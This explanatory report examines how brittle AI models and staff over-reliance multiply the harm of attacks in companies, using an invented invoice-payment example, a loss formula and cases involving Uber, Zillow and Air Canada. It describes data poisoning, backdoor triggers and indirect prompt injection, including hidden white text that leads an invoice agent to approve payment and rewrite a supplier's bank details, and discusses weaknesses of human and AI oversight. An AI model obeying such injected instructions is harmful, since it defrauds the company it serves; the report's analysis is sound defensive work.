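# Brittle models and over-reliance on AI decisions in companies: how they enlarge the harm of attacks, and what limits it

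## What robustness and over-reliance mean in a company

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to approve payments, screen job applicants, answer customers and operate software. Each of these systems has a model, the component that turns inputs, such as documents or messages, into outputs, such as decisions, text or commands to other programs. How much an attacker can gain from such a system depends partly on its robustness, which is how well the model keeps giving correct outputs when the inputs change, whether by accident or by an attacker's design. It also depends on how staff and connected systems act on the outputs. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that a reasonable check would have caught.

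A company can have a brittle model without over-relying on it, or the reverse. A brittle model may do little harm if reviewers check its decisions carefully. Even a robust model fails occasionally, and it may then do a lot of harm if reviewers have stopped checking.

### The invoice example

This section illustrates the terms with an invented company and invented figures. The company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month. A model reads each one, compares it with the purchase order and the supplier's record, and recommends payment or refusal. For invoices of €2,000 or more, a clerk sees the recommendation next to the document and confirms or overrules it. Below €2,000, the payment system carries out the recommendation without human review. In an ordinary month, 20 invoices are fraudulent. Some bill for goods that never arrived, and others combine a real supplier's name with a criminal's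 bank account details.

Before launch, the company ran the model on last year's invoices and compared its recommendations with what the accounts department had eventually established. The share of correct recommendations is the model's accuracy, which can be very high even if the model catches no fraud. Suppose that in one month the model gets all 9,980 genuine invoices right and all 20 fraudulent ones wrong. Its accuracy is 99.8%. The fraudsters notice that their invoices get paid and send 200 the next month, while the company receives the same number of genuine invoices. The model now approves ten times as many fraudulent invoices, but its accuracy falls only to 98.0% (9,980 out of 10,180).

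An average over past data weights each kind of input by how often it occurred, but an attacker has no reason to keep to that mix. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes accuracy as average-case performance and robustness as worst-case performance. A brittle model performs well on average but badly in the worst case, because it is accurate on familiar inputs and fails on slightly different or manipulated ones.

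Accuracy and robustness can also conflict. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack, while systems hardened against attack may lose some accuracy on ordinary inputs. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore doesn't show how robust a model is, and the model that is most accurate on last year's invoices may be more brittle than the other candidates.

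### Where wrong outputs come from

A model can fail without being attacked. For example, a large supplier moves to a new billing program that puts the tax where the total used to be, and the model reads the tax as the amount due. This is distribution shift, a change in the world that makes the inputs a model receives differ from those in its training or tests. Software that flags unfamiliar invoices for a person to check helps only up to a point. Vassilev and colleagues cite an impossibility result for detecting unfamiliar data where it overlaps with familiar data, and an old supplier's new layout may well overlap with its previous one.

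An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. In well-known cases from image recognition, small changes to pictures of stop signs led models to classify them as speed limit signs. Against the invoice model, a fraudster could send many small invoices with varied wording, layout and amounts, note which ones the company pays, and build a large invoice with the features of those. The large invoice only has to get a favorable recommendation from the model, even if it would not deceive a careful person. Buying a detector for such inputs does not avoid the problem because, as Vassilev and colleagues report, detecting them is equivalent to classifying them robustly.

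The tampering can start earlier, in the training data. Security researchers call this data poisoning. Suppose the company retrains its model every quarter on the invoices its clerks have paid. If a dishonest supplier sends slightly inflated bills and nobody disputes them, the next version of the model treats inflated bills from that supplier as normal. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data, perhaps an odd phrase in an invoice's footer, that later triggers the output he wants. The model works as before on every invoice without the phrase, so a test on ordinary invoices would not reveal the backdoor.

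Prompt injection works only on language models, which produce text in response to text. A program built on such a model typically passes it the company's instructions and the content of the invoice together, with no firm boundary between them. An attacker can therefore put instructions into the content, and the model may follow them as if its user had given them. In the invoice example, the attacker might add a line in white type on a white background, which a clerk would not see, stating that the finance director has approved this supplier and that the correct recommendation is payment.

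Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker never touches the system and only controls something it reads. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions himself. The indirect kind is harder for a company to deal with. Invoices, emails and job applications come from outside, and the victim is often the system's own user. Vassilev and colleagues also describe ways to hide the instructions, such as encoding them or having the visible text direct the model to a second document that contains the real attack. In March 2025 they judged that no available defence gave full protection, and they suggested that designers plan for injections wherever a model reads untrusted material.

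In a broad sense, a prompt injection is also an adversarial input. It has its own name because the attacker writes instructions, while other adversarial inputs disturb the data. Vassilev and colleagues leave plain inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, which suits a catalogue of attacks. A company has less reason to separate inaccuracy from attacks, since a misread total and a forged one can lead to the same wrong payment.

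### What a wrong output can do

A predictive model sorts or scores its inputs. Its outputs come from a fixed range, such as "pay" or "refuse", or a fraud score between 0 and 1. Each error concerns one invoice, and the harm depends entirely on what a person or another system does with the output. The white type on the white background has no special effect on this kind of model, because it does not follow instructions.

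A language-model assistant writes text for people to read, and its possible errors are not limited to a fixed set. It may summarise a contract and include a surcharge clause that isn't there. If an attacker injects instructions into its input, it may leave out the one fact that would have made a clerk suspicious, or give the clerk a link to a fake login page. The harm still depends on a reader acting on the output, but the reader now sees a fluent explanation as well as a verdict.

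An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, so its output may take effect without anyone reading it first. Vassilev and colleagues describe a loop in which software prompts a model, uses the output to choose a function and its inputs, runs the function, and puts the result into the next prompt. A wrong output therefore leads directly to a wrong action, and the next step starts from the result. Suppose the invoice system is an agent with access to the supplier register, and the hidden line instructs it to update a supplier's bank details. The agent changes the account and releases the payment. When the real supplier sends an invoice the following month, the model correctly recommends payment, but the money goes to the criminal because the register still contains the false bank details.

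*AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026), a Banque de France survey, found that 67% of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, which includes language models, and about a third used predictive AI. Most of the generative use was experimental or limited, and 12.7% of the firms with any AI applied it mainly in accounting and financial management. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reports that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

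Such numbers depend heavily on the method. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts AI use at 19.8% of US firms in early May, while NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* gives 78% for the US, based on a survey of senior executives a few months earlier. The Census survey includes the smallest employers and asks about the past two weeks, which probably explains part of the gap. Neither percentage separates firms that draft emails with a chatbot from firms that let a model approve payments.

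### Over-reliance and automation bias

In most of the American firms that use AI, a person apparently still handles its output before it takes effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a study of Census data by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), found that 66% of firms with AI used it solely to help with tasks, not to replace or create any, though only about a tenth of the businesses in the sample responded. The value of a person as a safeguard depends on how he or she treats a wrong output.

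Over-reliance means accepting a wrong output that a reasonable check would have exposed. A clerk who confirms a correct recommendation without reading it has not over-relied, though the same habit will let a wrong recommendation through. A clerk who pays a forgery that no reasonable check would have exposed has not over-relied either. Whether a check is reasonable depends on the stakes and the time available. Telephoning the supplier makes sense before paying €80,000 to a new account but is excessive for a €40 box of paper. The opposite mistake, overruling the system when it is right, delays payments and annoys suppliers.

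Automation bias, one cause of over-reliance, is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Psychologists studied it in aircraft cockpits long before companies had language models. It produces two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output. For example, a clerk pays an invoice because the model recommends it, even though the delivery record on the clerk's other screen shows that the goods never came. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. If clerks open only the invoices that the model marks as suspicious, they miss a duplicate bill that it did not mark.

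Errors of omission are harder to discover afterwards than errors of commission, because they leave no recommendation or approval to review. They also suit an attacker, who only has to submit an invoice that the system doesn't flag and doesn't need anyone's approval.

Over-reliance is also hard to see from outside because fraud is rare. If one invoice in 500 at the invented company is fraudulent, a clerk who confirms every recommendation without reading it will, on most days, leave the same record as a clerk who checks each one and agrees with it.

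There is less evidence on how attacks and reliance combine. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies suggesting that programmers who over-rely on AI coding assistants may write less secure code. They add that an attacker who can subtly manipulate AI outputs may create more risk as people rely more on those outputs.

A company can over-rely on a model even when no person reviews its recommendations. In the invented company, the payment system automatically executes the model's recommendations for amounts below €2,000. It checks that the recommendation has the right format and that the account number is valid, but it cannot check whether the company owes the money. The term "automation bias" doesn't fit here, because software has no such tendency. "Over-reliance" still fits if a reasonable check was possible, such as matching the invoice against the delivery record, and the people who connected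 the two systems left it out. Their decision then applies to every invoice below €2,000 until somebody revisits it. Whether the law allows a company to leave a given decision to a system is a separate question.

### Terms for measuring and limiting the harm

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of tested scenarios, in which the attacker gets the intended result. The two rates can differ widely for the same model. In a made-up example, a tester tries 20 ways of attacking the invoice system, 10 times each. Of the 200 attempts, 16 succeed, spread over 9 of the 20 scenarios, so the rate is 8% by attempts and 45% by scenarios. Either number is close to useless if the report doesn't name the unit.

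The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check, human or automatic, stops before they take effect. A company cannot calculate it from its ordinary records, because those lack the errors that nobody caught. It can measure the rate with seeded errors, which are known wrong outputs placed among real ones to see whether reviewers catch them. If the company mixes 50 false recommendations to pay into the clerks' queue and the clerks stop 30, the catch rate for errors of that type is 60% (again illustrative).

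An authority limit restricts what an AI system may do without approval. It must be enforced outside the model, because a prompt injection may override a limit written in the model's instructions. The €2,000 threshold is an authority limit if the payment system itself blocks larger transfers until a clerk confirms them. An automatic stop halts automated decisions when a measured signal crosses a set limit. For example, the invented company's payment system might send every invoice to a clerk once more than five suppliers' bank accounts have changed in a single day.

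## How the two weaknesses multiply the harm of an attack

To steal money from the invented company with a forged invoice, a fraudster first has to get the invoice to the model, which is easy because anyone can email the company an invoice. The model then has to recommend payment, and every later check, whether by a clerk or a rule in the payment system, has to miss the forgery. The fraudster can keep sending forged invoices until somebody notices, and the company may later recover part of what it paid.

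Research on attacks has concentrated on making the model err. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that fooling the model is only half of a successful attack, because the wrong output still has to affect the final decision. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025, first by keyword and then by using software to compare the abstracts with six human-related topics. After checking the results by hand, they found nine papers that dealt seriously with human factors. Such a search can miss papers, but even ten times as many would be only about 1% of the list.

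### The loss formula

The chain translates into a product:

expected loss = n × p × (1 − c) × L × (1 − r)

Here n is the number of attempts, p the chance that an attempt fools the model, c the catch rate, L the loss from each wrong decision that takes effect, and r the share of the loss that the company recovers. The result is an average over many attacks of the same kind, so a single attack may cause no loss or several times the average. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) uses the same core idea in a model of people who check AI output, where the final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the person fails to detect the error.

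The attack success rate per attempt is p if the attacker wants a wrong output, and p × (1 − c) if the attacker wants a payment. People easily confuse these two rates, and a vendor who tests only the model can measure the first but not the second.

Suppose fraudsters send the company 200 forged invoices of €8,000 each, and a clerk sees every recommendation because the amounts are large enough. If the company recovers 25% of whatever it pays, each successful forgery costs it €6,000. A fairly robust model (p = 5%) wrongly recommends payment 10 times. Careful clerks (c = 90%) stop nine of the 10, and the expected loss is €6,000. A brittle model (p = 20%) makes 40 wrong recommendations. Clerks who mostly confirm what they see (c = 14%) let 34.4 of them through on average, and the expected loss is €206,400. These figures are illustrative, as are the other two combinations in the table.

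| | Clerks catch 90% | Clerks catch 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of attempts fool the model | €6,000 | €51,600 |
| 20% of attempts fool the model | €24,000 | €206,400 |

The brittle model alone makes the loss 4 times as large, and the inattentive clerks alone make it 8.6 times as large. Together they make it 34.4 times as large (4 × 8.6). A company that assessed the two problems separately and added the results would expect an extra loss of €63,600, but the true figure is €200,400. A company can easily make this mistake if its security team tests the model and its accounts department supervises the clerks.

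The loss is proportional to the share of errors that the clerks miss, so the same drop in their catch rate matters more when the rate is high. A drop from 90% to 80% doubles the loss, while a drop from 20% to 10% raises it by an eighth.

Attackers also influence n and L. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency whose applications triple because applicants use AI, while better screening halves its error rate. The agency then makes 50% more harmful approvals. In the invoice example, a fraudster can avoid the clerks by billing €1,900, just under the €2,000 threshold. If the automatic checks catch none of these forgeries, even the robust model allows 10 payments and an expected loss of €14,250. That is more than twice the loss from the €8,000 invoices that careful clerks reviewed.

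### A catch is also an alarm

The formula assumes that the attacker completes all 200 attempts. But a clerk who stops a forgery also learns that somebody is sending forgeries. If the company halts payments at the first catch, each wrong recommendation has a chance c of ending the attack, so it takes an average of 1/c wrong recommendations to reach that catch. The company acts on all but the last, making an average of (1 − c)/c bad payments.

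With a catch rate of 90%, that is 0.11 bad payments, or about €670. With a catch rate of 14%, it is 6.1 payments, or about €36,900. Both losses are much smaller than before, but the lower catch rate now makes the loss 55 times as large, compared with 8.6 times when the attack continued regardless.

This calculation does not depend on p, provided that the attacker can make enough attempts. A robust model still gives the company more time. At a catch rate of 14%, the first catch comes after about 36 attempts if 20% of them fool the model, and after about 143 if 5% do. In the meantime, a real supplier may complain or a bank may query a transfer. Early discovery probably also raises r, since the attacker has had less time to move the money.

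In the best case, the company stops the attack at the first catch. But a clerk may overrule one recommendation, assume that the model misread a number, and open the next invoice, and the attack then continues. False alarms also make it hard to stop payments at the first catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked AI assessments of teaching videos identified 44% of the planted errors but also rejected 10% of the correct outputs. If clerks rejected genuine invoices at that rate, a company that halted payments at every rejection would do so about once every ten genuine invoices and would make few payments.

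### Why the catch rate falls under attack

A catch rate of 14% is plausible, since one experiment with human reviewers measured 13.6%. Other studies found higher rates that are still far below 90%. The rate was 44% in *EduPanel*, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The tasks differ too much to give a standard value for c, but the results show that professional knowledge doesn't guarantee a high one.

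Attackers have a reason to produce errors that look right, which are harder to catch. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, ran an experiment with 450 people who had to report illegal social media posts under the correct provision of German law. One group used an interface that highlighted a single provision and gave a short reason for it. They chose correctly 86.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46.0% when it was wrong.

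Across the two groups with AI assistance, accuracy fell most when the AI favoured a near miss, such as the provision on incitement instead of the one on hate speech, and least when it favoured a provision irrelevant to the post. The participants were not lawyers and each saw only one wrong suggestion, so the 46.0% figure is weak evidence about trained clerks. The finding that near misses do the most damage seems more likely to hold for them. In accounting, a near miss might be an invoice from a known supplier, for the usual goods and amount, with a new account number.

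*VerificAgent* (2025) reports a more favorable result. In a test of an agent that stores lessons from its past work, 13 of 60 malicious instructions passed the automated filters, and human reviewers then removed all 13. However, this is a small sample, and reviewers who catch 90% of such instructions would remove all 13 about one time in four. Some of the instructions were also easy to spot, such as one that told the agent never to ask permission before deleting old versions of files.

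Attackers can also target human oversight. *When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) studies manipulated explanations that preserve people's trust in wrong outputs. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) examines attacks on the people and software that oversee AI systems.

#### A good record lowers vigilance

The share of a model's errors that people catch also depends on how often the model has erred in the past. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research showing that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often. A more accurate model makes fewer errors, so people are more likely to miss those that remain.

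The financial incentive to check also weakens as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose a clerk receives a bonus of €1 for every correct decision, and a careful check always exposes a wrong recommendation. The check changes the outcome only when the model has erred. If the model errs on one invoice in 10, checking earns the clerk an average of 10 cents per invoice. If it errs on one in 500, checking earns 0.2 cents. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final outputs, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. Their proof assumes that people know the error rate and weigh only pay against effort. Professional pride or fear of blame also motivates many clerks to check, but those motives, too, get little reinforcement when almost every check finds nothing.

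Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes a working paper by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters assessed résumés with the help of a better or a worse AI. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the worse AI stayed more alert and critical.

Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary of research by Bastani and Cachon, lists a less accurate model among the choices managers might rationally make, because a less reliable system keeps people engaged. Under the loss formula, a weaker model that doubles p reduces the loss only if the clerks' miss rate falls by more than half, which means their catch rate has to rise from 14% to more than 57%. The summary also suggests a system that is predictably strong on some tasks and predictably weak on others, which seems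 easier to defend because people then know where to look.

An attack makes the problem worse because vigilance reflects the error rate of ordinary months, and the attacker can raise that rate overnight. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested something similar on an AI reviewer that checked short financial briefs. In 40 paired drafts, where the true share of faulty drafts was 30%, the reviewer looked up 7.2 fewer figures when its instructions put the share at 3%. The result is not direct evidence about people, but it suggests that a company may recreate the same weakness if it replaces its clerks with a second model and tells that model the first is highly accurate.

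Over longer periods, people may also lose the skill to check. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this with a minimum share of cases, h, on which people must do real work to keep their skill:

h = γ / (φπ + γ)

In this formula, π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from dealing with a failure, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. If φ is ten times γ, for example, people must work through half of all cases themselves when the failure rate is 10%, and 91% of them when it is 1%. The paper's own estimate for radiology is more than nine cases in ten. These figures come from a model, and the real rates of learning and forgetting in an accounts department may be quite different.

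#### Time pressure

Fan and colleagues (2025) cite research in which people under tight deadlines tended to follow the AI, while those with more time could verify its suggestions. They expect closer inspection in slow, high-risk work such as financial approval. This gives some reason to hope that the catch rate will be higher for €8,000 invoices than for smaller ones.

A company can force its staff to rush work that should be done slowly by giving too few people too many cases. If a clerk reviews 200 invoices in an eight-hour day, each one gets 2.4 minutes, and perhaps half that at the end of the quarter. An attacker who knows the company's calendar can send forged invoices then. Higher pay or stricter instructions would help only up to a point, since even a motivated clerk can't phone 200 suppliers in a day to verify their invoices.

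### Checks that share a blind spot

Multiplying p by (1 − c) is correct only if c is the catch rate for the errors that the attack produces. A company that measures c on a general sample of forgeries may get a very different number, because the forgeries that fool the model may also be the ones that fool people.

Suppose that 100 of the 200 forged invoices are crude and 100 are polished. The model wrongly recommends approving 2 crude ones and 38 polished ones, which makes 40 in total and p = 20%, as before. The clerks can spot 90% of crude forgeries but only 10% of polished ones. In a test with equal numbers of both, they would catch 50%, so the company would expect 20 of the 40 wrong recommendations to go through. But the clerks catch, on average, only 1.8 of the crude forgeries and 3.8 of the polished ones. That is 14% of the 40, and the remaining 34.4 are paid. The catch rate falls because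 the model has already removed most of the forgeries that the clerks would have recognised, not because the clerks have become lazy or too trusting.

Human and machine errors overlap in practice. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an older finding by Knight and Leveson that human teams make correlated mistakes even when they work independently. Eckhardt and Lee explained this correlation by the fact that some inputs are hard for everyone.

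The overlap between human and machine errors is only partial. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites evidence that the small alterations which reliably defeat image classifiers affect people measurably only under severe time limits, and then much less than they affect the models. An attack that exploits a peculiarity of the model may therefore look absurd to a clerk who has time to read the document. Hidden white text, though, leaves the invoice looking normal to the clerk. The paper concludes that a company has to measure whether a given person's errors are independent of a given machine's, and that the way the company organises the review can easily destroy that independence.

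Showing the clerk the model's verdict first can make the clerk's errors depend on the model's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) calls correlated errors the most dangerous case and gives uncritical deference to wrong AI outputs as an example. A clerk who would otherwise have questioned an invoice may accept it when the model recommends paying. The same paper argues that an AI system which advises or audits people adds safety even when it is imperfect, because its errors are largely unrelated to their lapses of attention. This is plausible for a model that looks for mistakes after the clerks have decided, but less convincing once the clerks rely on the model to find their mistakes.

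Adding a second approver helps less than it would if the two approvers' errors were independent. Suppose a clerk and a manager would each catch 60% of wrong recommendations if they worked alone. If their errors were independent, 16% would get past both (40% of 40%). If the manager misses 70% of what the clerk missed, 28% get past both. If the manager signs whatever the clerk has signed, 40% get past both, the same as with the clerk alone.

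Safety engineers have long had to account for dependence between errors. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, by Yang and Park, describes an established technique for estimating human error. The technique grades the dependence between successive actions in five levels, from zero to complete, and adjusts the probability of the second error accordingly. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes the corresponding point about using a second AI model as the checker: two correlated checks together miss nearly as much as one alone.

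### One model in many places

The formula treats the 200 attempts as separate trials with the same chance of success, which makes the robust model look safer than it is. An attacker who finds a forgery that works will reuse it. With p = 5%, the first success takes 20 attempts on average. If the remaining 180 invoices use the same trick and it works every time, the model makes 181 wrong recommendations instead of 10. Clerks who catch 90% would still let about 18 through, at a cost of about €109,000, unless the company stopped payments after the first catch. A success rate measured on varied attempts is therefore a poor predictor of the harm once an attacker has found a weakness.

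A company may also use the same model to pay invoices, approve refunds and change supplier records. A trick that works in one process may then work in the others, and the total loss is the sum of the losses from each. If ten companies buy the same system, a fraudster can develop an attack against one and use it on all ten. The average loss per company might be no higher than if they used ten different models that were equally easy to fool, but the losses would occur together, and the fraudster would need to develop only one attack.

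Human clerks vary more, so a forgery that deceives one may fail with another who knows the supplier personally or distrusts round numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot secretly work against its developers. It criticises the comparison of AI systems with employees on similar grounds. AI systems can act faster and at a larger scale, and more of them can fail in the same way at once. Their output may also exceed what people can realistically review. In the loss formula, these differences raise n and lower c at the same time.

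### When errors become visible

People's reactions to errors can also limit an attack. Fan and colleagues describe a loop in which users see the AI fail and stop relying on it, so the attacker can no longer influence their decisions through it. In their simulation of ten successive decisions, two attacks did more damage than any larger number. Two attacks did the most damage when one came at the beginning and the other at the end, after correct outputs had restored the user's trust.

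The researchers chose the simulation's rules for gaining and losing trust themselves, and they assumed that attacks never deceive a person who judges independently. They also counted the model's ordinary errors as part of the attacker's success. For a single attack, the reported advantage of waiting until the last decision comes entirely from these errors, which users accept for longer when nothing has alarmed them. The general loop is plausible, but the exact number and timing of attacks in the simulation do not predict what would happen in an accounts department.

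Experiments with people suggest that the effect is real but modest. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn $0.50 if it succeeded. The average bid was $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so five times as many failures lowered bids by less than a quarter. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as it had in the examples, the chance would have been worth $0.45 after one failure and $0.25 after five. But they had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may also have doubted their own skill.

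People may also be slow to change how much they trust a model. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, an automated aid's initial reliability affected how much people trusted it, but their trust did not follow later changes in its reliability, despite immediate feedback. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* adds that people often keep using an aid they know to be flawed because it saves them mental effort. Clerks who have worked with a good model for a year might therefore keep trusting it for some time after an attack begins.

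All of this depends on people seeing the errors. In these experiments, the researchers showed participants how the AI had performed or how well they themselves had done with its help. But a clerk who confirms a forged invoice sees a completed payment, which looks the same as a correct one. The company learns of the error when a real supplier asks for its money or an auditor compares the accounts, perhaps weeks later. Even then, the finance director may hear about it without anyone telling the clerk.

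## Documented cases of wrong or unchecked automated decisions

Companies rarely publish the figures needed for the loss formula. When an automated decision goes wrong in public, outsiders may learn the size of the fine or write-down, but seldom how often the system erred or how many errors people caught. Five documented cases still give some idea of where in the chain a loss arises. Three of them, at Uber, Zillow and Air Canada, involved no attack. In the other two, criminals deceived a Chinese tax platform's face recognition, and security researchers found a way to steal data through Microsoft's office assistant.

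Publicised cases are too selective for estimating how often automated decisions fail or what a failure typically costs. A company that pays a forged invoice has little reason to announce it, and may never notice. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 companies have an incident in one year, and that 990 of them lose €10,000 each while the other ten lose €50 million each. If the press reports all ten large losses and 1% of the small ones, the average reported loss is about €25 million, while the true average is about €510,000.

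### Uber's automatic deactivation of drivers

Uber's software decided whether some drivers could keep working and earning through the company. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* (Reuters) that Uber temporarily suspended drivers it suspected of fraud, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low customer ratings could also lead to suspension and, according to the Dutch data protection authority, to permanent removal if they persisted.

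Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for incidents between 2018 and 2022. *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an official summary from the European Data Protection Board, gives two grounds for the fine. Uber had let software make these decisions alone, which European law restricts when a decision seriously affects a person, and it had not told drivers enough about the process.

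No person reviewed a case before Uber's software blocked the driver's account. CNIL, France's data protection regulator, cooperated in the investigation, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". The finding concerns how Uber made the decisions and does not include an error rate, so it does not show how many of the suspended drivers had cheated.

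When cheating is rare, even accurate software can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that 100 of 10,000 drivers cheat, and that the software suspends 90 of them along with 2% of the honest drivers, or 198 people. About 69% of the suspended drivers have done nothing wrong, although the software has classified 97.9% of all drivers correctly. A reviewer could prevent some of these wrongful suspensions, for example by asking a driver about a detour and learning of a road closure.

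Uber disputes much of the authority's account. It told Reuters that the fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it did not make them permanent without human review. It also denied ever automating permanent removals, which contradicts the authority's finding about drivers with low ratings. An Uber spokesperson said the fraud process ended in 2021 and ratings-based deactivations ended in 2022, according to Nairametrics in *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The spokesperson said Uber's current policies include human review and a way for drivers to dispute a suspension.

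Uber has appealed the fine. The European Data Protection Board reported on 8 October 2026 that there was no final court decision. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) mentioned the appeal on 4 November but no ruling. The amount may change, since Sterling notes that courts often reduce or reverse large European fines after years of litigation.

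Uber argues, among other things, that the fine is disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe in 2021 for low ratings. The fine would be about €6.5 million for each of them, but Uber's count leaves out other years and all the fraud suspensions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that the authority has not published a total number of affected drivers. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is roughly 1.85% of that turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

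According to the authority, no person could have stopped a wrong deactivation before it took effect, so human review added nothing to the catch rate in the loss formula. A driver's later appeal counts as recovery, which is incomplete if the driver gets the account back but not the lost income.

The formula counts only wrong decisions, so it leaves out the fine. Under the authority's interpretation, Uber would have broken the law even if every suspended driver had cheated. A company that automates decisions about people therefore has to add a possible penalty as a separate cost, which a more accurate model does not reduce.

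The design of Uber's system would have suited an attacker. If low ratings alone can block an account, a group of customers can put a driver out of work by submitting false ratings, without any employee having to agree. Nothing in the authority's findings suggests that such an attack happened.

### Zillow's home purchases

Through its Zillow Offers business, the American property website Zillow bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To decide what to pay, it had to forecast each home's resale price. In the third quarter of 2021, it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). It then reduced the book value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive.

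Zillow (2021) announced in its quarterly results that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying programme, and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said home prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. When Zillow stopped signing new purchase contracts in October, it had instead cited a renovation backlog and limited capacity, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (2021). ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* gives the need for capital as a further reason.

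Zillow did not describe its pricing model in the announcement or say whether employees reviewed the offers. Employees may have checked every offer and overestimated prices as the model did, so the case is weaker evidence of over-reliance than Uber's.

The figures suggest that Zillow did not compare its past forecasts with actual sale prices before buying many more homes. A forecast remains untested until the home sells, and Zillow was buying more than three homes for each one it sold. Revenue from the programme had grown from $186 million to $1.17 billion within a year. A limit on the number of unsold homes would have reduced the loss, whatever caused the bad forecasts.

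A rising market can also hide such errors. If a company overpays for a home by 4% and prices rise by 6% before it resells, it still gets more than it paid, before renovation and selling costs. If prices rise by only 2%, the same error causes a loss. Michigan Public noted that housing prices had risen steeply before the closure. A slowdown after such a rise would be a distribution shift, though Barton mentioned only unpredictability.

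Sellers can make a pricing model's errors worse without intending harm, because they choose which offers to accept. In a made-up example, a model overvalues 100 homes by $20,000 each and undervalues another 100 by the same amount, so its average error is zero. If 60 owners in the first group accept and only 20 in the second, the company buys 80 homes and overpays by an average of $10,000. Zillow did not mention this effect, but it is a reason to test a pricing model on the homes a company buys rather than on all the homes it values.

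The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the quarter. Zillow planned to sell some 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average error was very roughly 8% of a home's price. An estate agent could easily make an error of that size on a single house. The error became expensive because Zillow repeated it thousands of times before the resale prices came in. In the loss formula, this corresponds to a large n and a late first catch.

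After Zillow stopped signing contracts to buy homes in October, it still expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on homes it had yet to buy. It had presumably committed to these purchases before the stop. The expected fourth-quarter loss makes up almost half of the combined loss of $544 million to $569 million. A company estimating how much an automatic stop would save therefore has to exclude losses on purchases it has already committed to.

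### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt used the chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for a flight. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book first and later apply for a bereavement fare, a reduced fare for people who travel because of a death in the family. Air Canada employees later explained that the airline did not allow this. Moffatt claimed 880 Canadian dollars, the difference between the two fares, at a tribunal in British Columbia. *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (Hedley, 2024) quotes these facts from the tribunal's ruling.

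Air Canada had published the correct rule. DWW's *BC tribunal finds Air Canada liable for inaccurate advice* points out that the chatbot's answer linked to the page with that rule, which contradicted the answer. An employee could have checked the chatbot's answers against the airline's policies by asking it common questions about fares before launch, and again whenever the airline changed a policy.

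Air Canada refused the refund but admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". According to Business Law Today, its representative pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. Before the tribunal, Air Canada argued that the correct information was elsewhere on its website and that it was not liable for what the chatbot told customers.

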